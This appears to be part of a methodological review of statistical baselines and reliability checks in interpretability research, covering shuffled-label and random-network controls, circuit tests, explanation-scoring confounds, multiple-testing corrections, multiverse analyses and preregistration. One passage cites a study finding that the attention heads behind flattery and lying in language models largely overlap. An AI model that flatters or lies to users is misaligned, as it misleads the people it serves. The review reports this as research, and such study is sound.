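| Shuffled labels | Trains the same probe on randomly reassigned labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit noise |
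| Random directions | Scores random directions in the same way as the learned one | Almost any direction would do |
| Untrained network | Applies the same method to the same architecture with random weights | The input and the architecture produce the result without any training |
| Text-only predictor | Trains a classifier on the words alone | The wording gives the answer away |
| Random circuit of equal size | Keeps or removes equally many random connections | Any circuit this large would do |

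The accuracy of the best constant guess depends on the task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), guessing from a token's position alone was right 50.0, 24.2 and 17.7 percent of the time on three tasks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored within 0.3 percentage points of those figures, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 93.8 and 100 percent.

Comparing a probe's score with scores from shuffled labels matters most when examples are few and activations have many dimensions. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested probes on networks that process brain signals. One probe, trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, had an AUC of 0.670. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled diagnoses, the average AUC was 0.517, but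 the scores varied so much that about one shuffle in ten did at least as well as the real labels.

The shuffle has to preserve everything except the claimed link. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which looks for the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket, shuffled labels only within each protein. Shuffling across proteins would also have changed the size of each protein's pocket and set the threshold too low.

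A text-only predictor, such as the word classifier in the researcher's plan, can rule out the possibility that a probe is only recognising words. Shuffled labels cannot rule this out. If true statements tend to contain different words from false ones, shuffling destroys that link too, so a probe can beat the shuffled baseline by recognising words. The embedding layer provides a similar check, because the network has not yet computed anything there. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At the embedding layer, the AUC was 0.500 when activations were read at the final full stop, which is the same in both sentences, and averaged 0.534 across six models when they were read at the last word, so word identity was contributing to the apparent truth signal.

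Random directions have proved an awkward baseline for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random values. One version had fixed random feature directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third could adjust its directions but had to keep each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders:

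| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of written explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version was not very random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the measures than about the autoencoders, which may have learned something that none of the four measures detects.

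Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four autoencoder designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

A finding can beat one baseline but not another. In *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), which compares groups of networks by what they are sensitive to, directions derived from shuffled labels scored 0.474, while random directions that went through the same ranking as the real ones scored 0.795. A result of 0.75 would beat only the first baseline.

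### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collected similar cases from AI, in which other researchers had obtained plausible heat maps, probes, autoencoder features and circuits from networks with random weights. In a small demonstration of their own, they randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which those averages varied most, correlated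 with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

These two results probably have different causes. The correlations may be accidents of testing many components, as in the salmon study. Cross-validation guards against such accidents, so the probe probably found real information. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the average of those vectors depends on which words the review contains. The untrained baseline shows how much a probe can read from the text without any contribution from the network's training.

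As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test. The researcher applies her whole method to B randomised copies of the network, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level. They tried the test on three probing tasks with 20 randomised networks each:

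- For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer differed significantly from the randomised networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so.
- For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers remained significant, and their advantage was much smaller than it had looked against guessing.
- For the latitude and longitude of place names, in the small model Pythia-160M, the final layers beat networks with trained embeddings and random layers. The paper's figures here contradict each other, since it describes a change from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

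With only 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and no result could stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing several layers. That correction, explained below, would need at least 239 randomised networks for twelve layers.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call this test "a very low bar". If a network has two parallel pathways that can each do a task alone, a circuit containing either pathway will beat a random network, even though neither circuit is the unique explanation. They suggest that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then report how uncertain the answer is. They describe this wider framework as tentative.

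### Random circuits and formal circuit tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three informal expectations about circuits into statistical tests. The expectations are that a circuit should do the task as well as the full model, that removing it should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and that it should contain no unnecessary connections.

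The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit outscores the model. Its null hypothesis is that the true share lies within 10 percentage points of one half. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the output changed when they removed one of the added connections. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing an added one.

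The tests covered two circuits compiled from known programs, which served as positive controls, and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
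| John and Mary | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year ("from 1732 to 17…") | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit passes these tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. With only 20 prompts, a circuit that outscored the model on 5 would pass the equivalence test, because a circuit with a true share of 40 percent would outscore the model on 5 or fewer prompts 13 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. Correcting for multiple tests also makes passing easier, because the more connections a circuit has, the stronger the evidence needed to call any one of them unnecessary.

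In two further tests, a circuit passes only if there is significant evidence in its favour. Both compare it with random circuits, which Shi and colleagues built from complete paths between input and output. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must match the full model's behaviour more closely than at least 90 percent of random circuits do. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and used a binomial test at the 5 percent level, so a candidate had to beat at least 96 of them.

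Of the four discovered circuits, the John-and-Mary and later-year circuits beat random circuits 90 percent of the size of the whole model, and the other two beat random circuits 30 percent of its size. Yet removing about half of the later-year circuit's connections, or about a fifth of the John-and-Mary circuit's, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

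The partial-necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random connections came from outside the circuit, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from anywhere in the model. However, when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the John-and-Mary or later-year circuit. This result disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so damage from removal is weak evidence by itself.

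Later studies have compared new circuits with random ones but have not rerun the 2024 tests on the old circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for recognising living things outperformed random sets by 86 to 94 percent in four models. Such random sets are a weak baseline because many may not connect the input to the output.

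Some studies use stricter comparisons. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the attention heads most important for flattery and for lying are largely the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two lists of 72 heads shared 57, when chance would give about one. Both lists could be concentrated in the same layers for some general reason, so the study also shuffled heads only within each layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) adds a false hypothesis as a control. After training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, an intervention on the John-and-Mary circuit changed the answer as predicted in 93 percent of pairs, compared with 3 percent for a random set of equal size and zero for the false hypothesis.

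The result can also depend on what replaces the missing activations. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a random set of heads did no worse than the circuit under one choice of replacement. When the replacements came from better-matched prompts, keeping only the circuit lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.28, while keeping only a random set lowered it by 0.65. Circuit size can affect the result too. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones until the comparison held size fixed.

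A circuit can beat random circuits without being the best one available. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found that the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness, the measure used in the sufficiency test, sometimes behaved worse on held-out data.

### Scoring an explanation without using it

Written explanations also need a baseline, and the obvious one is a scorer that does not see the explanation. Chen's October 2026 preprint, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the data that several public tools use for scoring. In fuzzing, a common scoring method, a language model receives an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, then classifies the marked tokens as fitting the explanation or not.

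Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores the results of such tests. Chen took 500 random features from GPT-2 small. The positive examples for these features were mostly 17-token extracts centred on the token where the feature was most active, so the centre token was almost always marked, whereas it was almost never marked in the negative examples. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked therefore does very well without using the feature's explanation. The negative examples also had more marked tokens on average (3.6 against 1.9), so counting the marks is another way to tell the two apart.

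The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

| Test data | Position of a mark | Number of marks | Language models with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current version of delphi (an open-source scoring tool), 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | None stored |

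The position cue did not replicate on the Gemma features, where the extracts are longer and the peak can fall anywhere in them, but the count cue was at least as strong there. In delphi, the position cue took a new form because the code always marks the same slot in a negative example. Neither rule applies to SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, because it shows its texts without marks.

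Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the tool's code. The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on a guess about which random seed the tool used. If the marks on the negatives were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The count rule does not depend on the seed.

OpenAI's older benchmark, which correlates predicted activations with real ones, has a different flaw. Its files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five texts gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the texts, so the order did not contribute to its score.

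A cue in the data does not prove that the published scores are misleading. Chen pre-registered a test of whether the centre cue changes how features rank, using a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. The test would count as showing harm if Jev's scores on the stored extracts correlated more strongly with the cue than with its scores on clean texts. The correlations were 0.512 with the cue and 0.732 with the clean scores, so the verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown". But the test had only 49 features, and on artificial rankings the same rule did not detect harm until the cue's weight reached 0.6, so it could easily have missed a moderate distortion.

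The extracts with cues are riskier as training data. Chen trained a small model on them to predict activations, and it scored 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 when trained without explanations.

Chen also derived what would remove the mark cues. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if positive and negative examples have the same distribution of marks and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Marking the negatives in the same way as the positives would therefore bring every such rule down to 0.5. Chen did not build examples of this kind, but did build texts without the position cue by cutting them at random places. On those, the best single position rule had a correlation of 0.015 with the real activations. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence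 that it was using them.

### The best of many useless candidates

All these baselines give the wrong answer if the researcher compares the best of many candidates with what a single useless candidate would score. Suppose she tests 20 useless probes on 20 items, where each probe is right half the time by luck. One probe scores 15 or more about 2.1 percent of the time. If the probes are independent, the chance that the best of them does so is

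1 − (1 − 0.0207)²⁰ = 0.34

The best score is usually at least 14. The numbers are much larger with sparse autoencoders. If a dictionary has 24,576 features and none of them is related to the concept, testing each at the 5 percent level gives about 1,229 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5 percent, no matter how the tests depend on each other. For the 20 probes, each test gets a level of 0.25 percent, and the passing score rises from 15 to 17. For a probe with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the chance of passing falls from about 80 percent to 41 percent.

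With 24,576 features, only a perfect score on the 20 items would pass, and with 18 items even a perfect score would fail. Adding relatively few items solves this. Detecting an accuracy of 80 percent against guessing, with 80 percent power, takes 18 items for a single test and about 80 items for 24,576 corrected tests.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its cut-off.

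The false discovery rate, the expected share of false passes among all passes, is a looser standard. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, then passes the tests with the i smallest p-values. It requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence.

Chen's comparison of rating scales for Jev shows all three at work. It compared five formats with a four-level scale:

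| Format | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | False-discovery cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, without the token's text | 0.0000004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Four levels, without the token's text | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Ten numerals | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Ten levels | 0.044 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Two levels | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ten-level scale would count as significantly different without a correction, but it misses all three corrected cut-offs. Chen, who used Holm's method, reports that the difference is not significant after correction.

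The standard depends on the claim. If a researcher announces that feature 8,014 represents sarcasm, a single false positive would make her claim wrong, so she needs a Bonferroni or Holm correction. If she wants a shortlist of features to study further, she can accept a few false positives and control the false discovery rate. She still needs a correction, because if 1,500 of the 24,576 features passed an uncorrected test at the 5 percent level, around four fifths of them could be false positives.

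She also has to define in advance which tests belong together, because the correction depends on how many there are. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a study of program writing rather than interpretability, registered a family of 20 tests. One result (p = 0.00125) was below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0025. Two others (p = 0.028 and p = 0.035) were significant only without the correction. If the family had not been fixed in advance, the researchers could have treated either of these as a separate question and reported it as a finding. As explained earlier, a criterion that requires every condition to pass needs no correction.

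### Repeating the whole search

Because neighbouring layers share errors, 32 layers offer fewer than 32 independent chances of a lucky result. A Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this and is often too strict. To build a search-matched null, which does adjust for it, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire search and records the best result, then does this a few hundred times. She compares the best result from the real labels with those from the shuffled labels, using the same p-value formula as for randomised networks.

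Vicidomini searched 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B for a direction that separates true from false statements, using 45 pairs. The best layer had an AUC of 0.938. Vicidomini then randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the search 200 times. The best AUC from each shuffled search averaged 0.588, and 5 percent of these searches exceeded 0.664. A researcher who found 0.65 in the original search and compared it with 0.5 could therefore mistake chance for a signal. None of the 200 shuffled searches reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

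The null distribution has to come from the same data as the result. On a harder set of 250 pairs, Vicidomini's best AUC was only 0.638, but its p-value was 0.005 because chance produces less extreme AUCs in larger samples.

The method also works for autoencoder features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. Under shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55 in 200 shuffles. Testing each of the 24,576 features separately would take at least 491,519 shuffles to reach a Bonferroni cut-off, whereas a null distribution built from the largest difference in each shuffle already corrects for the number of features. But the outcome depended on the statistic. When the study divided each difference by the feature's spread, shuffled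 labels gave larger values than the real labels, because the spread was mostly noise. The plan therefore has to specify the statistic as well as the search.

A search often has several stages, and each null trial has to repeat all of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reran its shortlisting, step-by-step selection and thresholds in each of 99 trials with swapped labels. It declared a case untestable if either the selection data or the evaluation data had fewer than eight independent pairs. The number of trials that match the real result is a binomial count, so even if none of the 99 does, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a match extends to 3.7 percent.

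Some researchers require several adjacent layers to pass, to avoid counting a layer that passed by chance. This helps less than it appears to because adjacent layers share errors. *One Mistake, Three Layers* found in simulations that a run of three passing layers could still be a serious false positive early in the network, and it required a run of five.

A researcher with fresh data can often avoid correcting for her search, because testing one frozen probe on that data is a single test, however many layers she searched to find it. If she tests three frozen probes and will report whichever passes, she has to correct for three tests. The search-matched null is most useful when she has too few examples to set any aside, or when she wants to know whether an exploratory result is worth a confirmatory test.

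Shuffled labels still cannot reveal that the wording gives the answer away, even if the researcher repeats the whole search. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, deals with both problems in one statistic:

T = max over layers of (probe's accuracy at that layer − accuracy of a nuisance predictor)

The nuisance predictor relies on incidental properties of the questions. The study repeatedly shuffles the labels, recomputes T after each shuffle, and compares the real T with the shuffled values. It uses ridge regression for the probes because its predictions are linear in the labels, so refitting a layer to a new shuffle takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

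## How analysis choices change the result

Suppose the researcher's probe labels 176 of her 200 statements correctly when it reads the activations at the final full stop. The lower confidence bound on its accuracy is about 83 percent, so the probe passes her 80 percent threshold. If she had averaged the activations over the whole statement instead, the probe might have labelled 158 correctly, and the result would have been inconclusive. The confidence bound accounts for chance in which 200 statements she drew, but not for her choice of where to read the activations. Even with 20,000 statements, when both bounds would be very tight, the two analyses would still disagree.

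A multiverse analysis measures how much a result varies with the analysis choices. The researcher lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, runs every combination and reports the spread of results. For example, three reading positions, two kinds of probe and two ways of setting the cut-off would give 12 analyses. The method comes from psychology, but it is also very useful in interpretability. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

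### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity*, an August 2026 preprint, used a multiverse analysis to examine whether two competent analysts would file the same statement under this requirement if they studied the same network with the same tool.

The study tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task). It crossed seven analysis choices, including the evaluation metric, ablation method and random seed, with every option taken from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program, without a language model, turned each circuit into a structured statement based on the circuit's layers and size.

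The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n_c of them produce claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1)/(N(N − 1)), summed over all claims c

If the researcher's 12 probe analyses gave eight passes, three inconclusive results and one failure, 31 of the 66 pairs would agree, so the flip rate would be 0.53.

The study's date-stamped plan registered a flip-rate threshold of 0.20. With only two possible claims, a flip rate of 0.20 means that about 89 percent of specifications agree. The observed flip rate was 0.732 (95 percent interval 0.725 to 0.738), about what four equally common claims would give. If two laboratories each picked one of the successful specifications at random, they would, without either doing anything wrong, report different claims nearly three times out of four.

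The most common claim came from 41.1 percent of the specifications. Under the study's proposed standard, a claim is fit to file at tolerance α if at least 1 − α of the specifications support it, so a 10 percent tolerance requires 90 percent agreement. Standardizing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 0.594.

### The effect of circuit size

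Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. Each specification determined how many edges (connections between components) its circuit had, and the number ranged from 10 to 10,000. Two analysts could therefore file different claims just because one had kept more edges. When the study removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27, still above the threshold.

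| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The flip rate of 0.27 at fixed size probably understates how much circuit discovery results depend on analysis choices. From 5,000 edges upwards, every specification gives the same claim, but so does every random circuit, presumably because a circuit that large reaches all the layers. Agreement was inevitable at those sizes, and without those two rows the flip rate is about 0.45.

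Size also explains why the comparison with random circuits reversed. Discovered circuits looked less consistent than random ones when the study pooled all sizes. But only about a fifth of the pooled pairs compare circuits of the same size, so the pooled figures mostly reflect how claims change with size. At fixed size, the discovered circuits have a flip rate of 0.27, compared with about 0.42 for random circuits if each size gets the same weight as before. The discovered circuits' advantage comes entirely from those with 200 edges or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, they are less consistent.

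The study has quite good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Pairs of circuits were right about equally often, but on different prompts. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so size cannot explain the low agreement.

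The study also reports that the typical pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 4 percent, meaning that they shared 4 percent of the edges that appeared in either. This figure is weaker evidence, because two circuits of very different sizes score low even if the larger contains the smaller. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit, for example, cannot score above 0.1 percent.

### How far the flip rate can be trusted

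The interval of 0.725 to 0.738 is narrow because the grid was large, but it comes from one network doing one task. A repeat on Pythia-160M was registered but had not yet been run.

The discard rate is also a concern. Of the specifications, 52 percent gave no claim, one of the seven discovery objectives never ran, and the surviving specifications are unevenly spread across the metrics. The discards probably don't change the pooled result, because the flip rate would have been about 0.46 even if every discarded specification had produced the most common claim. The fixed-size figure is much closer to the threshold, so it doesn't have that margin.

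The map from circuits to claims seems to me the weakest part of the design.

The map was written for this study, and a different one would give a different flip rate. A map that recorded only whether a circuit contained any attention heads would probably give a rate near zero, while one that listed every edge would give a rate near 1. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. A careful analyst would probably not file a claim based on one of those circuits, so part of the measured disagreement is between analyses that had found very little.

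### Circuits that change with the data

*Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, varied the data as well. Its three authors also worked on the dead-salmon test.

The importance of a single edge on one prompt is how much patching that edge changes the model's output. When these scores were computed exactly in GPT-2 small, their standard deviation across prompts was about half their mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that most researchers need for larger models, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

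Averaging removes much of this noise. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation equal to the mean, the standard error of the average is 10 percent of the mean. But a circuit includes only the edges that meet some cut-off, so a small error can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts (drawn with replacement), on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits for two of their three models.

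| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| John and Mary, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |

Across all models and tasks, the bootstrap average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap average is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small exceeds that threshold, and that circuit has a single edge.

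It is odd that resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them all did. The bootstrap circuits were also much less faithful. On the John and Mary task in Llama 3.2 1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. However, with the same settings and no resampling, their circuit for this task had an error of 65 percent. The original and new datasets therefore seem to differ in some other way, and the gap between the two sets of results may have little to do with the bootstrap.

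Changing the settings on fixed data had larger effects. In instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings gave later-year circuits with errors of 19 or 20 percent, so a researcher could not have used faithfulness to choose among them. Yet one of these circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, and they shared only three.

Circuit size also distorts this comparison. For John and Mary in the base model, one method found seven edges and another found 448. The larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one, since their Jaccard index was 0.016, or 7/448. The index was low because the circuits differed so much in size.

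Only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 later-year circuits found with many settings varied at once. The methods were far more consistent in which edges they left out than in which they included, and the paper's list of frequencies shows only four edges in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

Two analyses can also disagree without either being wrong, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a behaviour has a unique explanation under the field's own criteria. More data will not make the circuits converge if the explanation is not unique, though more data or a better method will if they differ because of sampling noise or a crude approximation. Méloux and colleagues say their results cannot separate these two possibilities. They tested one family of discovery methods on three simple tasks,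 and computed exact scores only in GPT-2 small.

### Noise in sparse autoencoder benchmarks

Researchers choose between sparse autoencoder designs by comparing benchmark scores, often from a single run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a single-author preprint, audits the scores in SAEBench, a suite that Chanin helped build.

The first test held the autoencoder fixed and ran each benchmark five times with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two autoencoders with one run each must differ by about

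2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The multiplier is 2.78 and not the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Written explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
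| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for other classes lose less accuracy. With 50 features switched off, the smallest reliable difference between scores is nearly as large as the score itself.

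Rerunning a benchmark doesn't measure the variation that comes from training. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and scored every run at nine points during training. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. For probing with one feature on five datasets, the choice of variant accounted for 5 percent of the variance and the training seed for 71 percent.

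On nine scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner among the four variants, but winners picked at random would all differ 38 percent of the time. Chanin does not count these disagreements as separate evidence.

A benchmark can give repeatable results and still rank autoencoders wrongly. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a probe on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the N autoencoder features most associated with it. Chanin tested the benchmark on artificial data with known features. Better autoencoders tended to score higher with N = 10 (a rank correlation of 0.65) but lower with N = 500 (−0.64). Even at N = 10, an autoencoder built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A researcher could therefore register N = 500 in good faith, follow a valid plan, and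 still favour a worse autoencoder.

Chanin recommends dropping both benchmarks. The case for doing so is stronger than the evidence for the exact variance shares, which come from three seeds and one language model.

### Fixing one analysis or reporting them all

One response is to fix a single analysis in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry around autoencoder features in Gemma, fixed its hypotheses, decision rule and analysis, then ran the analysis once. The result was the opposite of the study's prediction.

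Fixing the analysis in advance keeps its false-pass rate at the stated level, but the result can still depend on which analysis was chosen. Another team could register a different one, follow it faithfully and reach the opposite verdict. A researcher may also know beforehand which options favor her claim. The John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small has been public for years, so anyone who registers a new test of it has probably seen how the usual metrics behave.

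The other response is to report every defensible analysis, which shows when a result depends on one favorable setting. However, the choice of which analyses to include can still skew the result. If a software library offers four versions of one ablation method and one version of another, the first method counts four times as much as the second. *Explanation Multiplicity* included only analyses its library could run, so it left out optimal ablation, a well-regarded method. Poor analyses also count as much as good ones, and all of them can share a flaw, such as using prompts from the same few templates.

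A multiverse analysis also doesn't provide an error rate. The researcher's 12 analyses all use the same 200 statements, so their results are not independent, and a binomial bound on the number of passes would be meaningless. If she reports the spread of results without a rule for interpreting it, she can still describe eight passes out of 12 as "broadly robust".

She can combine the two responses. Her plan could name the full-stop reading as the main analysis and also require at least ten of the 12 analyses to score above 80 percent. If the main analysis passed but only six of the others scored above 80 percent, the result would be inconclusive. Like any added condition, this one lowers power somewhat but cannot raise the false-pass rate. The extra 11 analyses might take a few minutes for a probe, but each may require a new search for circuits in a large model, so she will probably have to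 vary only the two or three choices that matter most.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits that provably stay the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount. That would address some of the instability Méloux and colleagues found under resampling, but not the effect of changing the metric or ablation method.

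## Fixing the plan and proving when it was fixed

Naming one main analysis before knowing the result protects the researcher's verdict only if readers can tell that she did so. Anyone can write a plan after a test and backdate it. She therefore needs to lock the plan and have a record of its date that doesn't depend on her word.

### From pilot to verdict

For the truth probe, the procedure could have seven steps:

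1. She runs a pilot, in which she searches the 32 layers, trains the probe, fixes bugs and estimates how many statements she needs. No pilot result counts towards the verdict.
2. She writes the plan, with the pass criterion, the main analysis and the wording of each verdict.
3. She freezes the plan, the code, the probe's weights and the list of 5,000 statements by computing a hash of each file.
4. She gets a time stamp by sending the hashes, or the files themselves, to someone who records when they arrived.
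5. She runs the test once.
6. She applies the rule and accepts the verdict.
7. She logs every deviation, with its date, its reason and what she already knew when she made it.

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A researcher can publish the plan's hash immediately and the plan later, and readers can check that the two match.

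Hashing the plan works only if the researcher keeps the exact file. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of when language models decline to answer, kept the hash of its frozen design but not an exact copy. Readers cannot recompute the hash, so they have to trust the study's log of what changed. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the analysis program stops if any script differs from the frozen version, unless the researchers have amended the list of hashes. The paper names those amendments.

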